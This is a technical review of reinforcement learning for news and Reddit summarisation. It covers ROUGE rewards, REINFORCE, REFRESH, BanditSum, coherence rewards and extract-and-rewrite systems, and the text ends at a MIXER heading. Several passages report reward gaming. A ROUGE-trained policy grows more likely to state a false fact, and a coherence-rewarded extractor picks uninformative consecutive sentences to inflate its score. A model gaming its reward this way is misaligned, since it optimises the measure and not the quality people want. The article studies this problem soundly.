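# Reinforcement Learning for Text Summarisation: ROUGE Rewards, Learned Rewards and Human Judgement

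## Background: summaries, ROUGE and training by reward

Automatic text summarisation produces a short version of a document that keeps its main information. Most research systems of the past decade are neural networks, usually trained on documents paired with human-written summaries, which they learn to reproduce. In reinforcement learning, the network instead produces its own summary, a procedure gives that summary a numerical score called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make summaries with high rewards more probable. The network, which assigns a probability to every possible summary of a document, is called the policy. The method works only to the extent that summaries with higher rewards are also ones that people judge to be better.

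### Two kinds of summary, two datasets

*Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of summary by where their words come from. An extractive summary consists of passages, usually whole sentences, copied from the document. An abstractive summary may use words and phrases that the document does not contain. Copying ensures a basic level of grammar and accuracy, but paraphrase and generalisation are possible only in an abstractive summary. Although the paper's own system was abstractive, it copied whole article sentences 35% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the human-written summaries.

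For reinforcement learning, extractive and abstractive summarisation differ mainly in the number of possible outputs. A policy that picks three sentences from a 39-sentence article has 9,139 possible extracts, while one that writes a ten-word headline from a 10,000-word vocabulary has 10<sup>40</sup> possible sequences, nearly all of them nonsense.

Much of the work on reward training uses one of two datasets. The first, CNN/DailyMail, was originally built for question answering. Its makers took the bullet-point highlights that accompany stories on the two news sites, blanked out a name in each, and had a program fill in the blank. *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond* (Nallapati et al., 2016) rejoined the bullets and treated them as a summary of the story. This produced about 287,000 training pairs, plus about 25,000 for validation and testing. The average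 article has 781 tokens (words and punctuation marks), and the average summary has 56. *Ranking Sentences for Extractive Summarization with Reinforcement Learning* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) gives a typical example, a CNN story about the mosquito-borne virus Chikungunya. Its three highlights report North Carolina's first case, list the regions where the virus is common, and note that it is painful but not deadly. The last highlight repeats the story's fourteenth sentence almost word for word.

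The TL;DR dataset is named after "too long; didn't read", the phrase Reddit users put before a short version of their own post. The full collection has about three million posts. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI cut this to 123,169 for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), keeping only posts whose summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens so that length would distort comparisons less. About two thirds of the remaining posts are about relationships. In one, a 20-year-old man asks for tips before his first real date, a bike ride to the beach, and his summary asks what to bring and what to do.

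In both datasets each document comes with a single human-written summary, the reference summary, and most automatic scoring starts from it.

### ROUGE

People are the natural judges of a summary, but judging takes them a long time. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, estimated that even a simple manual evaluation at the Document Understanding Conference, a large American summarisation contest, would take more than 3,000 hours. His alternative, the Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation, counts the words that a candidate summary shares with a reference summary.

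ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. In general, let $m_n$ be the number of n-word sequences that candidate and reference have in common. Precision is the share of the candidate's sequences that match, recall the share of the reference's sequences that match, and F1 combines the two:

$$P_n = \frac{m_n}{\text{sequences in candidate}}, \qquad R_n = \frac{m_n}{\text{sequences in reference}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 P_n R_n}{P_n + R_n}$$

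Lin defined ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 as recall alone. Recall favours longer summaries, since a candidate that copied the entire document would contain most of the reference's words. Work on CNN/DailyMail generally reports F1 instead.

ROUGE-L replaces the count with the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Precision is the length of this subsequence divided by the length of the candidate, and recall is its length divided by the length of the reference. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one word pair with it, so ROUGE-2 gives them the same score. ROUGE-L gives 0.75 to the first candidate, which has the right order, and 0.5 to the second, which reverses who killed whom.

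A smaller case shows where counting goes wrong. Let the reference be "police arrested two men", and compare two candidates:

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "police arrested three men" | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.75 | No |
| B: "officers detained a pair of men" | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | Yes |

Candidate A shares three of its four words with the reference, so precision and recall are both 3/4. Candidate B shares only "men", which gives a precision of 1/6, a recall of 1/4 and an F1 of 0.20. The one word that makes A false lowers its score no more than a harmless synonym would. Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, list several variants of ROUGE that accept synonyms and paraphrases, and note that none replaced the original.

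More references would help with only part of this problem. When there are several, Lin's package scores a summary against the reference it matches best, so a second reference reading "officers detained two men" would raise B's score from 0.20 to 0.60 but would not lower A's.

### Why the first three sentences are hard to beat

Trained news summarisation systems have to compete with lead-3, an untrained baseline that copies the first three sentences of the article. On CNN/DailyMail, See and colleagues found that lead-3 scored 40.34 on ROUGE-1, 17.70 on ROUGE-2 and 36.57 on ROUGE-L (F1 on a scale of 100). Their own best system scored 39.53, 17.28 and 36.38. Two years later, Kryściński and colleagues still found the best models only slightly ahead of lead-3.

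Part of the explanation is that journalists put the most important facts first and the background after, a layout called the inverted pyramid. When Kryściński and colleagues had people mark the important sentences in 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, nearly 60% of the marks fell in the first third of the article, about 25% in the middle and 15% at the end. See and colleagues raised their ROUGE scores by cutting the input from 800 tokens to 400. Trained models also learn to favour the opening. Grenander, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Countering the Effects of Lead Bias in News Summarization*, argue that they favour it too much and do worse on articles whose key content comes late. According to *Leveraging Lead Bias for Zero-shot Abstractive News Summarization* (2019), shuffling an article's sentences or putting a random sentence at the top markedly lowers most models' performance.

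The scoring also makes it safer to repeat an article's opening in its original wording, because the reference summary is hard to predict. See and colleagues describe an article about smugglers who offer migrants discounts for bringing more passengers. "Smugglers profit from desperate migrants" would be a fair summary, but it scores zero because the highlight the journalists happened to write has none of those words. Readers also disagree about what belongs in a summary. Kryściński and colleagues asked five people per article which sentences mattered, in articles of about 17 sentences. On average, fewer than one sentence per article got three or more votes.

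Lead-3 also does well on measures other than ROUGE, which suggests that it does more than exploit a crude score. See and colleagues also tried METEOR, which accepts word stems, synonyms and paraphrases, and lead-3 won by a wider margin. Stiennon and colleagues' paid raters gave lead-3 an average of 6.23 out of 7 and the CNN/DailyMail references only 5.54. Lead-3 summaries were about 50% longer, which helps with coverage, but they still scored 5.68 after a correction for length. The researchers then examined the 20 comparisons, out of 143, in which lead-3 had won by three points or more. In 13 of them the reference omitted a key point, often because the highlights were written for readers who had seen the headline, which the dataset leaves out. Ten of the 20 references contained information that was not in the article.

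This limits how good summaries can get when the reward measures closeness to those references. A policy that matched them perfectly would earn the maximum ROUGE and produce summaries that raters like less than the article's first three sentences. Stiennon and colleagues chose TL;DR for training largely because simple copying does poorly there.

### Supervised training and its two mismatches

The ordinary way to train an abstractive model uses the reference directly. Write $x$ for the document and $y^*_1, \dots, y^*_T$ for the words of its reference summary. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters:

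$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y^*_t \mid y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{t-1}, x)$$

At each position the model receives the document and the correct words so far, and the loss is small if it gives high probability to the next correct word. Suppose the reference is again "police arrested two men" and the model has reached "police arrested". If it gives "two" a probability of 0.5, this position adds 0.69 to the loss, and if it gives 0.1, the position adds 2.3. The loss at this position does not depend on how the remaining probability is divided among other words. Probability on "three", which leads to a falsehood, adds exactly as much to the loss as probability on "a", which might have led to "a pair of men". Stiennon and colleagues give this equal treatment of invented facts and synonyms as one reason why likelihood differs from quality.

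Two further problems arise when the trained model is used. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) named one of them exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. During training, the words before each prediction always come from the reference, but in use the model has no reference and continues from its own earlier words. If one of those is wrong, the model faces a situation its training never covered, so the next word is more likely to be wrong too, and errors build up along the sentence.

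One possible fix is to feed the model some of its own words during training while keeping the reference as the target, but Ranzato and colleagues show that the next target word may then not fit what the model has written. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has produced "I took a walk", the next target is still the fifth word of the reference, so training pushes the model to write "walk" again. Once the model departs from the reference, it makes more sense to judge the finished text than each word.

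The other mismatch is that researchers train models on the probability of individual words but compare them by ROUGE, which scores whole summaries. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, point out that a document has many valid summaries that differ in wording and order. The cross-entropy loss penalises any departure from the reference summary, while ROUGE allows for some variation.

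Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, can't be applied directly to ROUGE because ROUGE has no useful derivative with respect to the network's parameters. A tiny change in the parameters shifts the word probabilities slightly, but the output words stay the same and so does the score. A larger change swaps one word for another, and the score jumps.

### REINFORCE

The way round this is to raise the average score of the summaries that the policy would produce, rather than the score of any one summary. The average depends smoothly on the probabilities even though ROUGE itself moves in steps. Ronald Williams published the resulting rule, REINFORCE, in 1992, and Ranzato and colleagues brought it to text generation. For a document $x$, let $r(y)$ be the reward of summary $y$. The expected reward is

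$$J(\theta) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)$$

Taking the gradient touches only the probabilities, because the reward of a given summary is a fixed number that does not depend on $\theta$:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_y r(y)\, \nabla p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Since the derivative of $\log p$ is the derivative of $p$ divided by $p$, one can replace $\nabla p_\theta$ with $p_\theta \nabla \log p_\theta$. The sum then becomes an average over summaries drawn from the policy:

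$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[\, r(y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

Training by reward samples a summary, scores it, and raises its log-probability in proportion to the score. Because the reward is only a multiplier, it doesn't need to be differentiable. It can be ROUGE, a person's rating or the output of another network.

Computing the exact average would require scoring every possible summary, so researchers sample very few. Both Ranzato and colleagues and Narayan and colleagues used one summary per document at each step. The resulting estimate is right on average but can be far off in any one case. Every word in the summary also receives the same multiplier, so if "police arrested three men" scores 0.75, the update makes "three" more probable along with "police".

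Subtracting a baseline $b$ (unrelated to the lead-3 baseline) from the reward reduces the noise. The multiplier becomes $r(y) - b$, so only samples whose reward exceeds $b$ become more probable. The average gradient stays the same if $b$ does not depend on the summary drawn, because the extra term is $b$ times the gradient of the sum of all probabilities, which is zero since that sum is always 1. Ranzato and colleagues trained a small regression to predict the reward and used its prediction as $b$. Paulus and colleagues used the score of the summary that the model writes when it always takes its most probable word, a method called self-critical training.

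The police example is small enough to work through. Suppose that A and B are the only possible summaries, with their ROUGE-1 scores as rewards, and that the policy has one parameter $\theta$, with the probability of A equal to $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta = 0$ each summary has probability 0.5. The gradient of the log-probability is then +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. With a step size of 1, a single update looks like this:

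| Summary drawn | Reward | Change in θ, no baseline | New probability of A | Change in θ, baseline 0.475 | New probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (false) | 0.75 | +0.375 | 0.593 | +0.1375 | 0.534 |
| B (true) | 0.20 | −0.100 | 0.475 | +0.1375 | 0.534 |

The average change equals the exact gradient, +0.1375, with or without a baseline. Without one, drawing B makes B more probable because its reward is above zero, and only repeated draws correct the mistake. With the mean reward of 0.475 as the baseline, either draw gives the same update. The baseline removes all the noise here because there are only two summaries and they are equally probable, but in a real system it only reduces the noise.

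Either way, the algorithm has done its job, and the policy is now more likely to report three arrests instead of two.

In practice, a policy also needs a sensible starting point. Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain REINFORCE to converge within a reasonable time from random parameters, because random word sequences almost never receive a useful reward. So they trained with cross-entropy first and introduced the reward gradually.

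### What can vary, and what the score is for

Systems that use this procedure differ in what the policy chooses, what scores the result, and how the score changes the policy. Narayan and colleagues' REFRESH chooses sentences, while Paulus and colleagues' system chooses words. The score may come from overlap with a reference summary, a network trained on human ratings, or a check against the source document. Many later systems replace REINFORCE with PPO, which limits the size of each update, and add a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. Of these choices, the score most directly affects whether people will like the summaries.

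Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, observes that scores for evaluating systems and scores for training them both assign a text a number that should agree with human judgement. A researcher who evaluates with ROUGE applies it to summaries that already exist. If it sometimes scores a false summary above a true one, those errors may largely cancel over thousands of articles and leave the ranking of systems intact. In training, the errors may not cancel, because the policy moves towards whatever scores well, including whatever scores well by mistake. Gehrmann connects this with Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Paulus and colleagues, who trained on ROUGE, also warned that the score can rise with no gain in readability or relevance.

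In the headline-writing experiments of Ranzato and colleagues, training on ROUGE-2 raised the model's ROUGE-2 from 13.01 to 16.22 but lowered its BLEU, a word-overlap score borrowed from machine translation, from 8.16 to 5.80. Training on BLEU instead raised BLEU to 9.32 and ROUGE-2 to 15.1. Since two scores that both count matching words can move in opposite directions, a gain in the score used for training is weak evidence of a gain in anything else. Improvement has to be tested with a measure that wasn't used in training, preferably human judgement.

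## Choosing sentences with ROUGE as the reward

### Building a summary as a search

The first reinforcement learning systems for summarisation extracted sentences, and their rewards did not use reference summaries. In *Framework of Automatic Text Summarization Using Reinforcement Learning*, Ryang and Abekawa (2012) summarised sets of ten news articles on one topic, with a limit of 665 bytes per summary. Their program starts with an empty summary and at each step either inserts a sentence or stops. Only when it stops does it receive a reward, which is the score of the finished summary, or a penalty if the summary is too long. The score is higher when the chosen sentences resemble the documents as a whole and come early in them, and slightly lower when the sentences resemble each other.

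Because the reward comes only at the end, it can be any score computed from the finished text. The exact optimisation methods of the time, by contrast, needed a score that splits into parts for each sentence or pair of sentences. The program practises 300 times on the same set of articles. It learns to predict the final score of an unfinished summary from 104 features, such as which of the 100 most important words the summary already covers. It then builds its final summary by always taking the step with the highest predicted score.

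Ryang and Abekawa compared the learned program with an exact optimiser, which finds the extract with the highest possible score. The learned program never quite reached that score, yet its summaries had a higher ROUGE-1, 39.0 against 34.7. Ryang and Abekawa suggest this happened because the features are coarse. Many different extracts have the same features, so the program learns the average score for a type of summary. A summary of a good type may be better than the single extract that ranks highest on an imperfect score. No readers compared the two sets of summaries, so the evidence that optimising the score more fully made them worse comes only from ROUGE.

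Rioux, Hasan and Chali (2014), in *Fear the REAPER*, concluded that the score needed improving. They kept its structure but measured similarity with ROUGE's formulas, counting the longest common subsequence and shared sequences of one to four words, with extra weight on two-word sequences. They still compared summaries with the source documents, so the reward was reference-free. ROUGE-1 against the human summaries rose from 39.0 to 40.3 and ROUGE-2 from 9.5 to 11.4. When the program received the score after every insertion instead of once at the end, ROUGE-1 fell from 39.8 to 33.0. The program adds up its rewards without discounting later ones, so in that version it was maximising the total score of all its unfinished summaries rather than the quality of the final one. Three annotators gave four of its summaries average marks between 3.4 and 4.0 out of 5, but they marked no other system's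 summaries.

Both programs learn from scratch on every new set of articles. The systems of 2018 instead train one policy on hundreds of thousands of articles and then apply it to new ones. During training they can compare each output with a human-written reference summary, so they use its ROUGE score as the reward.

### How REFRESH ranks sentences

REFRESH, Narayan and colleagues' system, has three parts. One of them, the sentence encoder, turns each sentence into a list of 350 numbers. It slides filters over windows of one to seven words and keeps only the strongest response of each filter, so it can detect an important name or event anywhere in the sentence.

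The document encoder is an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence step by step while updating a memory. It reads the encoded sentences from last to first, so the article's opening is the last part added to its memory. Its final state represents the whole document.

The extractor, another LSTM, then goes through the sentences in their normal order and computes the probability that each belongs in the summary, given the document and the labels of the sentences before it. REFRESH ranks the sentences by this probability and takes the top three for a CNN article or the top four for a DailyMail article, since the highlights average 2.6 and 4.2 sentences.

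The reward of an extract is the mean of its ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L F1 scores against the highlights.

### Which sentences to teach

An extractor trained with ordinary supervised learning needs a label for every sentence, 1 for "include" and 0 for "leave out". CNN/DailyMail has no such labels, so researchers derive them from the highlights. Narayan and colleagues show what goes wrong with the Chikungunya story, whose 31 sentences they number from 0.

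One method labels each sentence separately according to how well it matches the highlights. In this story it marks 12 of the 31 sentences as worth including, far more than a summary can hold. A model trained on such labels tends to produce long and repetitive summaries, because the labels don't show when two good sentences contain the same information.

The other common method looks for the set of sentences with the highest ROUGE as a whole. Here the best set is sentences 0, 11 and 13, with a mean ROUGE of 59.3. These three get the label 1 and all others get 0. But the pairs (0, 13) and (11, 13) are shorter and score almost as well, at 57.5 and 57.2. Training on only the best set also treats sentence 1, which appears in the fourth and fifth best sets, the same as an irrelevant sentence.

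Predicting each sentence's own ROUGE score would not solve the problem either. Sentence 3 scores 35.6 by itself, second only to sentence 13, yet it is in none of the five best sets, probably because it is long. Its first 12 words, "Chikungunya is primarily found in Africa, East Asia and the Caribbean islands", match the second highlight exactly, but the other 34, about American health officials and West Nile virus, lower the precision of any extract that includes them. Sentence 11, "Other states have also reported cases of Chikungunya", has only eight words, so it lowers precision only slightly.

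So the extract with the highest reward leaves out one of the three points the journalists highlighted. The set (0, 3, 13) touches on all three but scores 54.2, slightly below the 54.5 for sentence 13 alone, which says that an unnamed virus is painful but not deadly.

### Training on a fixed set of good extracts

Plain REINFORCE draws its extracts from the policy itself, and an untrained policy draws mostly poor ones. Narayan and colleagues therefore prepare a short list for each article before training starts:

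1. Score every sentence by itself against the highlights and keep the ten best.
2. Form every combination of these ten up to the maximum length. For CNN, with at most three sentences, this gives 10 singles, 45 pairs and 120 triples, or 175 extracts.
3. Score all the combinations and keep the best 5 for CNN or the best 15 for DailyMail.

At each training step, the algorithm draws one extract from this list and raises its log-probability in proportion to its ROUGE score. The public code matches this description. Narayan's training commands there have "singlesample-from-moracle" in their names, and "oracle" is the usual word for an extract chosen using the reference summary. The commands set the number of samples to 5 for CNN and 15 for DailyMail.

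The short list changes what kind of training this is. Write $C(x)$ for the list of $k$ extracts prepared for document $x$. If each is equally likely to be drawn, the average update follows the gradient

$$\frac{1}{k} \sum_{y \in C(x)} r(y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

REINFORCE averages over extracts drawn from $p_\theta$, which changes as the policy learns, whereas here the list and the rewards are fixed in advance and only $\log p_\theta$ depends on the network. The formula is therefore the gradient of an ordinary likelihood objective with several "correct" extracts per article, each weighted by its ROUGE score. This is an interpretation of the algorithm, which Narayan and colleagues describe as REINFORCE with a restricted search space.

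For the Chikungunya story, the weights hardly matter. The five best sets score 59.3, 57.5, 57.2, 57.1 and 56.6, so each gets between 19.7% and 20.6% of the total weight. ROUGE therefore affects training almost entirely through which five sets it selects. The table shows what the policy learns from them. The last column gives the share of the total weight that belongs to sets containing each sentence. Leaving aside the influence of earlier labels, training pushes the sentence's probability towards this share.

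| Sentence | ROUGE alone | In the best set? | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: the virus has reached North Carolina | 21.2 | Yes | 0.60 |
| 1: it is the state's first reported case | 18.1 | No | 0.40 |
| 3: where the virus is common, and fears in the US | 35.6 | No | 0 |
| 11: other states have reported cases | 13.4 | Yes | 0.40 |
| 13: the virus is painful but not deadly | 54.5 | Yes | 1.00 |

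The top three are still 0, 11 and 13, but sentence 1 is now a close fourth. This improvement on the single best set comes from having several good examples, not from the policy's own trial and error.

Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016) use the same approach explicitly for speech recognition and machine translation in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*. They sample training outputs from a fixed distribution in which an output $y$ has probability proportional to $e^{r(y)/\tau}$, and train on them by likelihood. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the samples may differ from the reference. The reward determines how often an output appears in training, rather than how much it counts as in REFRESH, but on average both methods are weighted likelihood training. Norouzi and colleagues list three advantages over REINFORCE: the distribution stays fixed while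 the network learns, the samples are good from the start, and training can begin from random parameters. REFRESH shares these advantages, and it trained in about 12 hours on one GPU. In Narayan and colleagues' tests, MIXER, Ranzato and colleagues' gradual move from cross-entropy to reward, did worse than an earlier model trained on single best sets of sentences.

The drawback is that the policy never receives rewards for its own choices. If it comes to favour a poor extract that is not on the list, plain REINFORCE would eventually sample that extract and, with a baseline, make it less probable. REFRESH can lower that extract's probability only indirectly, by making the extracts on the list more probable.

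### A small gain in ROUGE and a large one with readers

On the CNN/DailyMail test articles, Narayan and colleagues compared REFRESH with a lead baseline that takes as many opening sentences as REFRESH selects:

| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Ranked first by readers | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | 39.6 | 17.7 | 36.2 | 11% | 36.3% |
| Pointer-generator | 39.5 | 17.3 | 36.4 | 14% | 28.7% |
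| REFRESH | 40.0 | 18.2 | 36.6 | 35% | 66.3% |
| Human highlights | – | – | – | 39% | – |

The pointer-generator is See and colleagues' abstractive system, which can write a word from its vocabulary or copy one from the article. REFRESH, lead and the pointer-generator have nearly equal ROUGE scores. REFRESH scores 0.4 higher than lead on ROUGE-1, but this gain depends on how the text is prepared, since See and colleagues' version of the same baseline, lead-3, scores 40.3. A similar network trained on individual labels reached only 35.5, but it differs from REFRESH in more than its training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward.

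The last two columns come from two small studies of the same 20 articles, ten from CNN and ten from DailyMail. In the ranking study, five participants read each article and ordered the four summaries by how informative and fluent they were, with no ties. They put REFRESH first or second 77% of the time and last 7%. REFRESH's lead over the other two systems was statistically significant, but its difference from the human highlights was not.

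For the other study, Narayan and colleagues wrote 71 factual questions based on the highlights, with two to six per article. Five people per summary then tried to answer the questions using only that summary. A correct answer earned one point, and a partly correct answer earned half a point.

One article shows how a small difference in wording can matter a lot to a reader. It reports that a SkyWest plane made an emergency landing in Buffalo after a passenger lost consciousness. Lead and REFRESH share their first two sentences, on the landing and the passenger's treatment. Lead's third sentence is about rebooking the other passengers, while REFRESH's is about the Federal Aviation Administration, which first reported a pressurisation problem and said it would investigate. The highlights mention that the agency later backtracked, and one of the questions asks who did so. Only a reader of REFRESH's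 summary can work out the answer. The effect on ROUGE is small, because two of the three sentences are the same and REFRESH's third adds only a few matching words.

The questions also favour REFRESH because they come from the highlights, and REFRESH learned from extracts that overlap with highlights. A score of 66% shows that this training found sentences with the right content, not just the right words, but it doesn't show that the extracts would work equally well for readers who want something else from the article.

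The ranking study avoids this problem because the participants judged the summaries against the article. But ranking can make small differences look large, since a summary that is slightly better on most articles comes first on most of them, whereas ROUGE averages the size of the advantage. The study also used only 20 articles, compared with 11,490 for ROUGE, so a handful on which lead happened to do badly could also account for much of the gap. And readers do not always dislike lead. Stiennon and colleagues' raters later scored lead-3 above the highlights, while these five participants placed it well below them.

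Together, the studies are fair evidence that people preferred REFRESH's extracts to the opening sentences. They only weakly support ROUGE as the right thing to maximise, because a ROUGE gain of 0.4 did not suggest so strong a preference.

### Three other designs

Three more systems from 2018 trained a sentence extractor on ROUGE, but each changed a different part of the procedure. *BanditSum* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2018) let the policy sample whole extracts by itself. *Learning to Extract Coherent Summary via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu and Hu, 2018) added a learned measure of coherence to the reward of its system, RNES. In *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (Chen and Bansal, 2018), the extractor passes each sentence to a second network that rewrites it, and receives a reward for each sentence.

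| System | What the policy chooses | Reward | ROUGE-1 / 2 / L |
|---|---|---|---|
| REFRESH | Labels for all sentences, trained on a fixed list | Mean of three ROUGE F1 scores | 40.0 / 18.2 / 36.6 |
| BanditSum | Three sentences as one action | Mean of three ROUGE F1 scores | 41.5 / 18.7 / 37.6 |
| RNES | Yes or no for each sentence in turn | Weighted ROUGE plus coherence | 41.0 / 18.6 / 37.4 |
| Extract and rewrite | The next sentence, or stop | ROUGE-L per rewritten sentence, ROUGE-1 at the end | 40.9 / 17.8 / 38.5 |

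#### A whole extract as one action

BanditSum takes its name from the contextual bandit, a learning problem in which each situation calls for a single choice and gives a single reward. The situation is the document, and the choice is a sequence of three sentences. The network reads the whole document and gives each sentence an affinity $a$ between 0 and 1. It then draws three sentences without replacement, each time in proportion to the affinities that remain. With $z$ for the sum of all affinities, the probability of drawing sentences $i$, $j$ and $k$ in that order is

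$$\frac{a_i}{z} \cdot \frac{a_j}{z - a_i} \cdot \frac{a_k}{z - a_i - a_j}$$

Suppose four sentences have affinities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 2. The chance of drawing the first sentence and then the second is 0.9/2 × 0.6/1.1, or about 0.25. During training, the network also occasionally picks a sentence at random to keep exploring.

For each article, Dong and colleagues draw 20 extracts in this way. They use Paulus and colleagues' self-critical baseline, which here is the ROUGE score of the extract that the policy currently scores highest. Training without a baseline lowered ROUGE by about two points. Their method is REINFORCE proper, with samples from the policy, and it needs no labels or pre-training. It takes about 76 hours for three passes over the data, compared with 12 hours for REFRESH, though REFRESH's figure excludes the time spent preparing its lists.

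Dong and colleagues also argue that systems which decide on sentences from the top down favour early ones. To test this, they trained BanditSum and two versions of RNES from random parameters on 50 articles whose best sentences come late. BanditSum found better extracts, and found them sooner. The models were scored on the same articles they had trained on, so the result shows how well each one searches but not how it would do on new articles with late key sentences.

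BanditSum scored 1.5 ROUGE-1 points higher than REFRESH, nearly four times REFRESH's own gain over the lead baseline, but human judges saw little difference between the two. On the 20 articles from the REFRESH study, four volunteers gave BanditSum an average overall rank of 1.50 and REFRESH 1.53, where 1 is better and 2 is worse. Dong and colleagues read this as a sign that the exact policy gradient improves quality, but a difference of 0.03 on only 20 articles is too small to support that conclusion.

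In the separate rankings, volunteers found BanditSum less repetitive (mean rank 1.30 against 1.55) but thought REFRESH covered the content better (1.34 against 1.58). Their extracts from a story about an airstrike in Yemen show both differences. REFRESH's extract mentions twice that the dead man, Ibrahim al-Rubaish, had been in American detention. BanditSum's mentions it once and uses the space for official confirmation of his death. But it leaves out the opening sentence, the only one in either extract that identifies him as a leader of al Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula.

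#### Coherence as part of the reward

An extract can have high ROUGE and still read badly, because ROUGE takes no account of whether one sentence follows from another. Wu and Hu trained a separate network to judge this. It takes two sentences and returns a coherence score between −1 and 1. Each training example consists of a sentence $A$ from a news article, the sentence $B^+$ that really follows it, and a wrong sentence $B^-$ from nearby in the same article. The network lowers the loss

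$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + \text{Coh}(A, B^-) - \text{Coh}(A, B^+)\big)$$

which is zero once the true successor scores at least 1 higher than the wrong one. On new articles the network preferred the true successor 71.3% of the time, against 50% for guessing. No human ratings went into it; the order of sentences in published articles served as the lesson.

The reward for an extract is then its weighted ROUGE plus $\lambda$ times the summed coherence of neighbouring sentences in the extract. When Wu and Hu set $\lambda$ to 1 or 0.1, ROUGE fell quickly and the policy came to select runs of consecutive sentences that carried little information. The coherence network was trained to recognise consecutive sentences and gives them high scores, so selecting them was the easiest way to earn the reward. At 0.005, the coherence part of the reward dropped to about zero. Both parts rose together only at 0.01.

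Their experiments also supply the controlled comparison that REFRESH lacks. The same extractor scored 37.75 on ROUGE-1 after supervised training and 41.25 after further training with ROUGE alone as the reward, so reward training clearly does raise ROUGE. Adding coherence brought it down slightly, to 40.95. Three volunteers then compared the outputs of these last two versions on 50 articles, again with 1 for the better summary and 2 for the worse, or 1 for both in a tie:

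| Version | ROUGE-1 | Informativeness | Coherence | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE reward only | 41.25 | 1.18 | 1.33 | 1.49 |
| ROUGE plus coherence | 40.95 | 1.13 | 1.09 | 1.21 |

The version with the lower ROUGE did better on every measure, most clearly on coherence. For an article about shifting continents, the ROUGE-only extract opens with "That's according to one researcher", so the reader can't tell what "that" refers to. The other version includes the preceding sentence. There were only three volunteers, but this is a cleaner test than the comparisons between whole systems, because the two versions differ only in their reward. It shows that a policy trained on ROUGE alone can miss something readers care about, and that even a crude second score can recover some of it.

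#### A reward after each sentence, then rewriting

Chen and Bansal split summarisation between an extractor and a rewriter. The extractor picks sentences one at a time, taking into account those it has already picked. The rewriter shortens and rephrases each chosen sentence, so the final summary is abstractive.

The extractor and the rewriter both start with supervised training. For each sentence of the reference summary, Chen and Bansal find the article sentence with the highest ROUGE-L recall. The extractor learns to pick that sentence, and the rewriter learns to turn it into the reference sentence. They then freeze the rewriter's parameters and train only the extractor with reinforcement learning.

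The extractor receives a separate reward for each sentence it chooses, whereas REFRESH and BanditSum give one reward for the whole extract. The rewriter rewrites each chosen sentence, and the reward is the ROUGE-L F1 between the result and the reference sentence in the same position. A good sentence in the wrong position may therefore receive little reward. The extractor can stop at any point, and the reward for stopping is the ROUGE-1 of the entire summary. Any sentence beyond the number in the reference receives no reward, so the policy learns how long a summary should be. Another network, the critic, learns to predict the coming reward, and its prediction serves as the baseline.

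Reinforcement learning raised the full system's ROUGE-1 from 38.4 to 40.0, and a final step that removes repeated phrases raised it to 40.9. Rewriting the first three sentences of each article gave only 37.4, so the choice of sentences matters. When the extractor was used without the rewriter, reinforcement learning raised its ROUGE-1 from 40.2 to 41.5 but lowered its METEOR score from 22.8 to 22.4.

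Chen and Bansal had three crowd workers per article compare their final system's summaries with the pointer-generator's on 100 articles. Their system won 137 judgements on relevance and lost 120, with 43 ties. On readability it won 133 and lost 128. Margins this narrow could easily be due to chance, although the system was more than a point ahead on ROUGE-1 and two points ahead on ROUGE-L. No human judges compared the versions with and without reinforcement learning, so how much readers gained from the reward is unknown. Later researchers did collect human ratings comparing this system with REFRESH.

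Chen and Bansal froze the rewriter because they feared that rewarding individual words would raise ROUGE at the expense of fluency. When they tried training it by reward, ROUGE did not improve. The danger is limited in a purely extractive system because journalists wrote every sentence it outputs, whereas a policy that chooses its own words can produce disfluent ones. An extractive policy can still exploit ROUGE by leaving out a long but important sentence or by opening with a stray "that".

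## Writing words with ROUGE as the reward

### One score for a hundred choices

A policy that writes its own summaries chooses one word at a time. In Paulus and colleagues' system, the policy either picks each word from a 50,000-word vocabulary or copies it from the article, and a summary can have up to 100 tokens. Even without copying, there are about 10<sup>470</sup> possible 100-token summaries.

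The policy receives a single reward for all these choices when the summary is finished, whereas an extractive policy makes only three or four choices per reward.

Supervised training makes the search manageable. Ranzato and colleagues describe its effect using perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, which is about 10,000 for an untrained model and 50 for a good trained one. For a 15-word headline, this drop reduces the number of realistic candidates from 10<sup>60</sup> to roughly 10<sup>25</sup>.

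### MIXER: handing over a few words at a time

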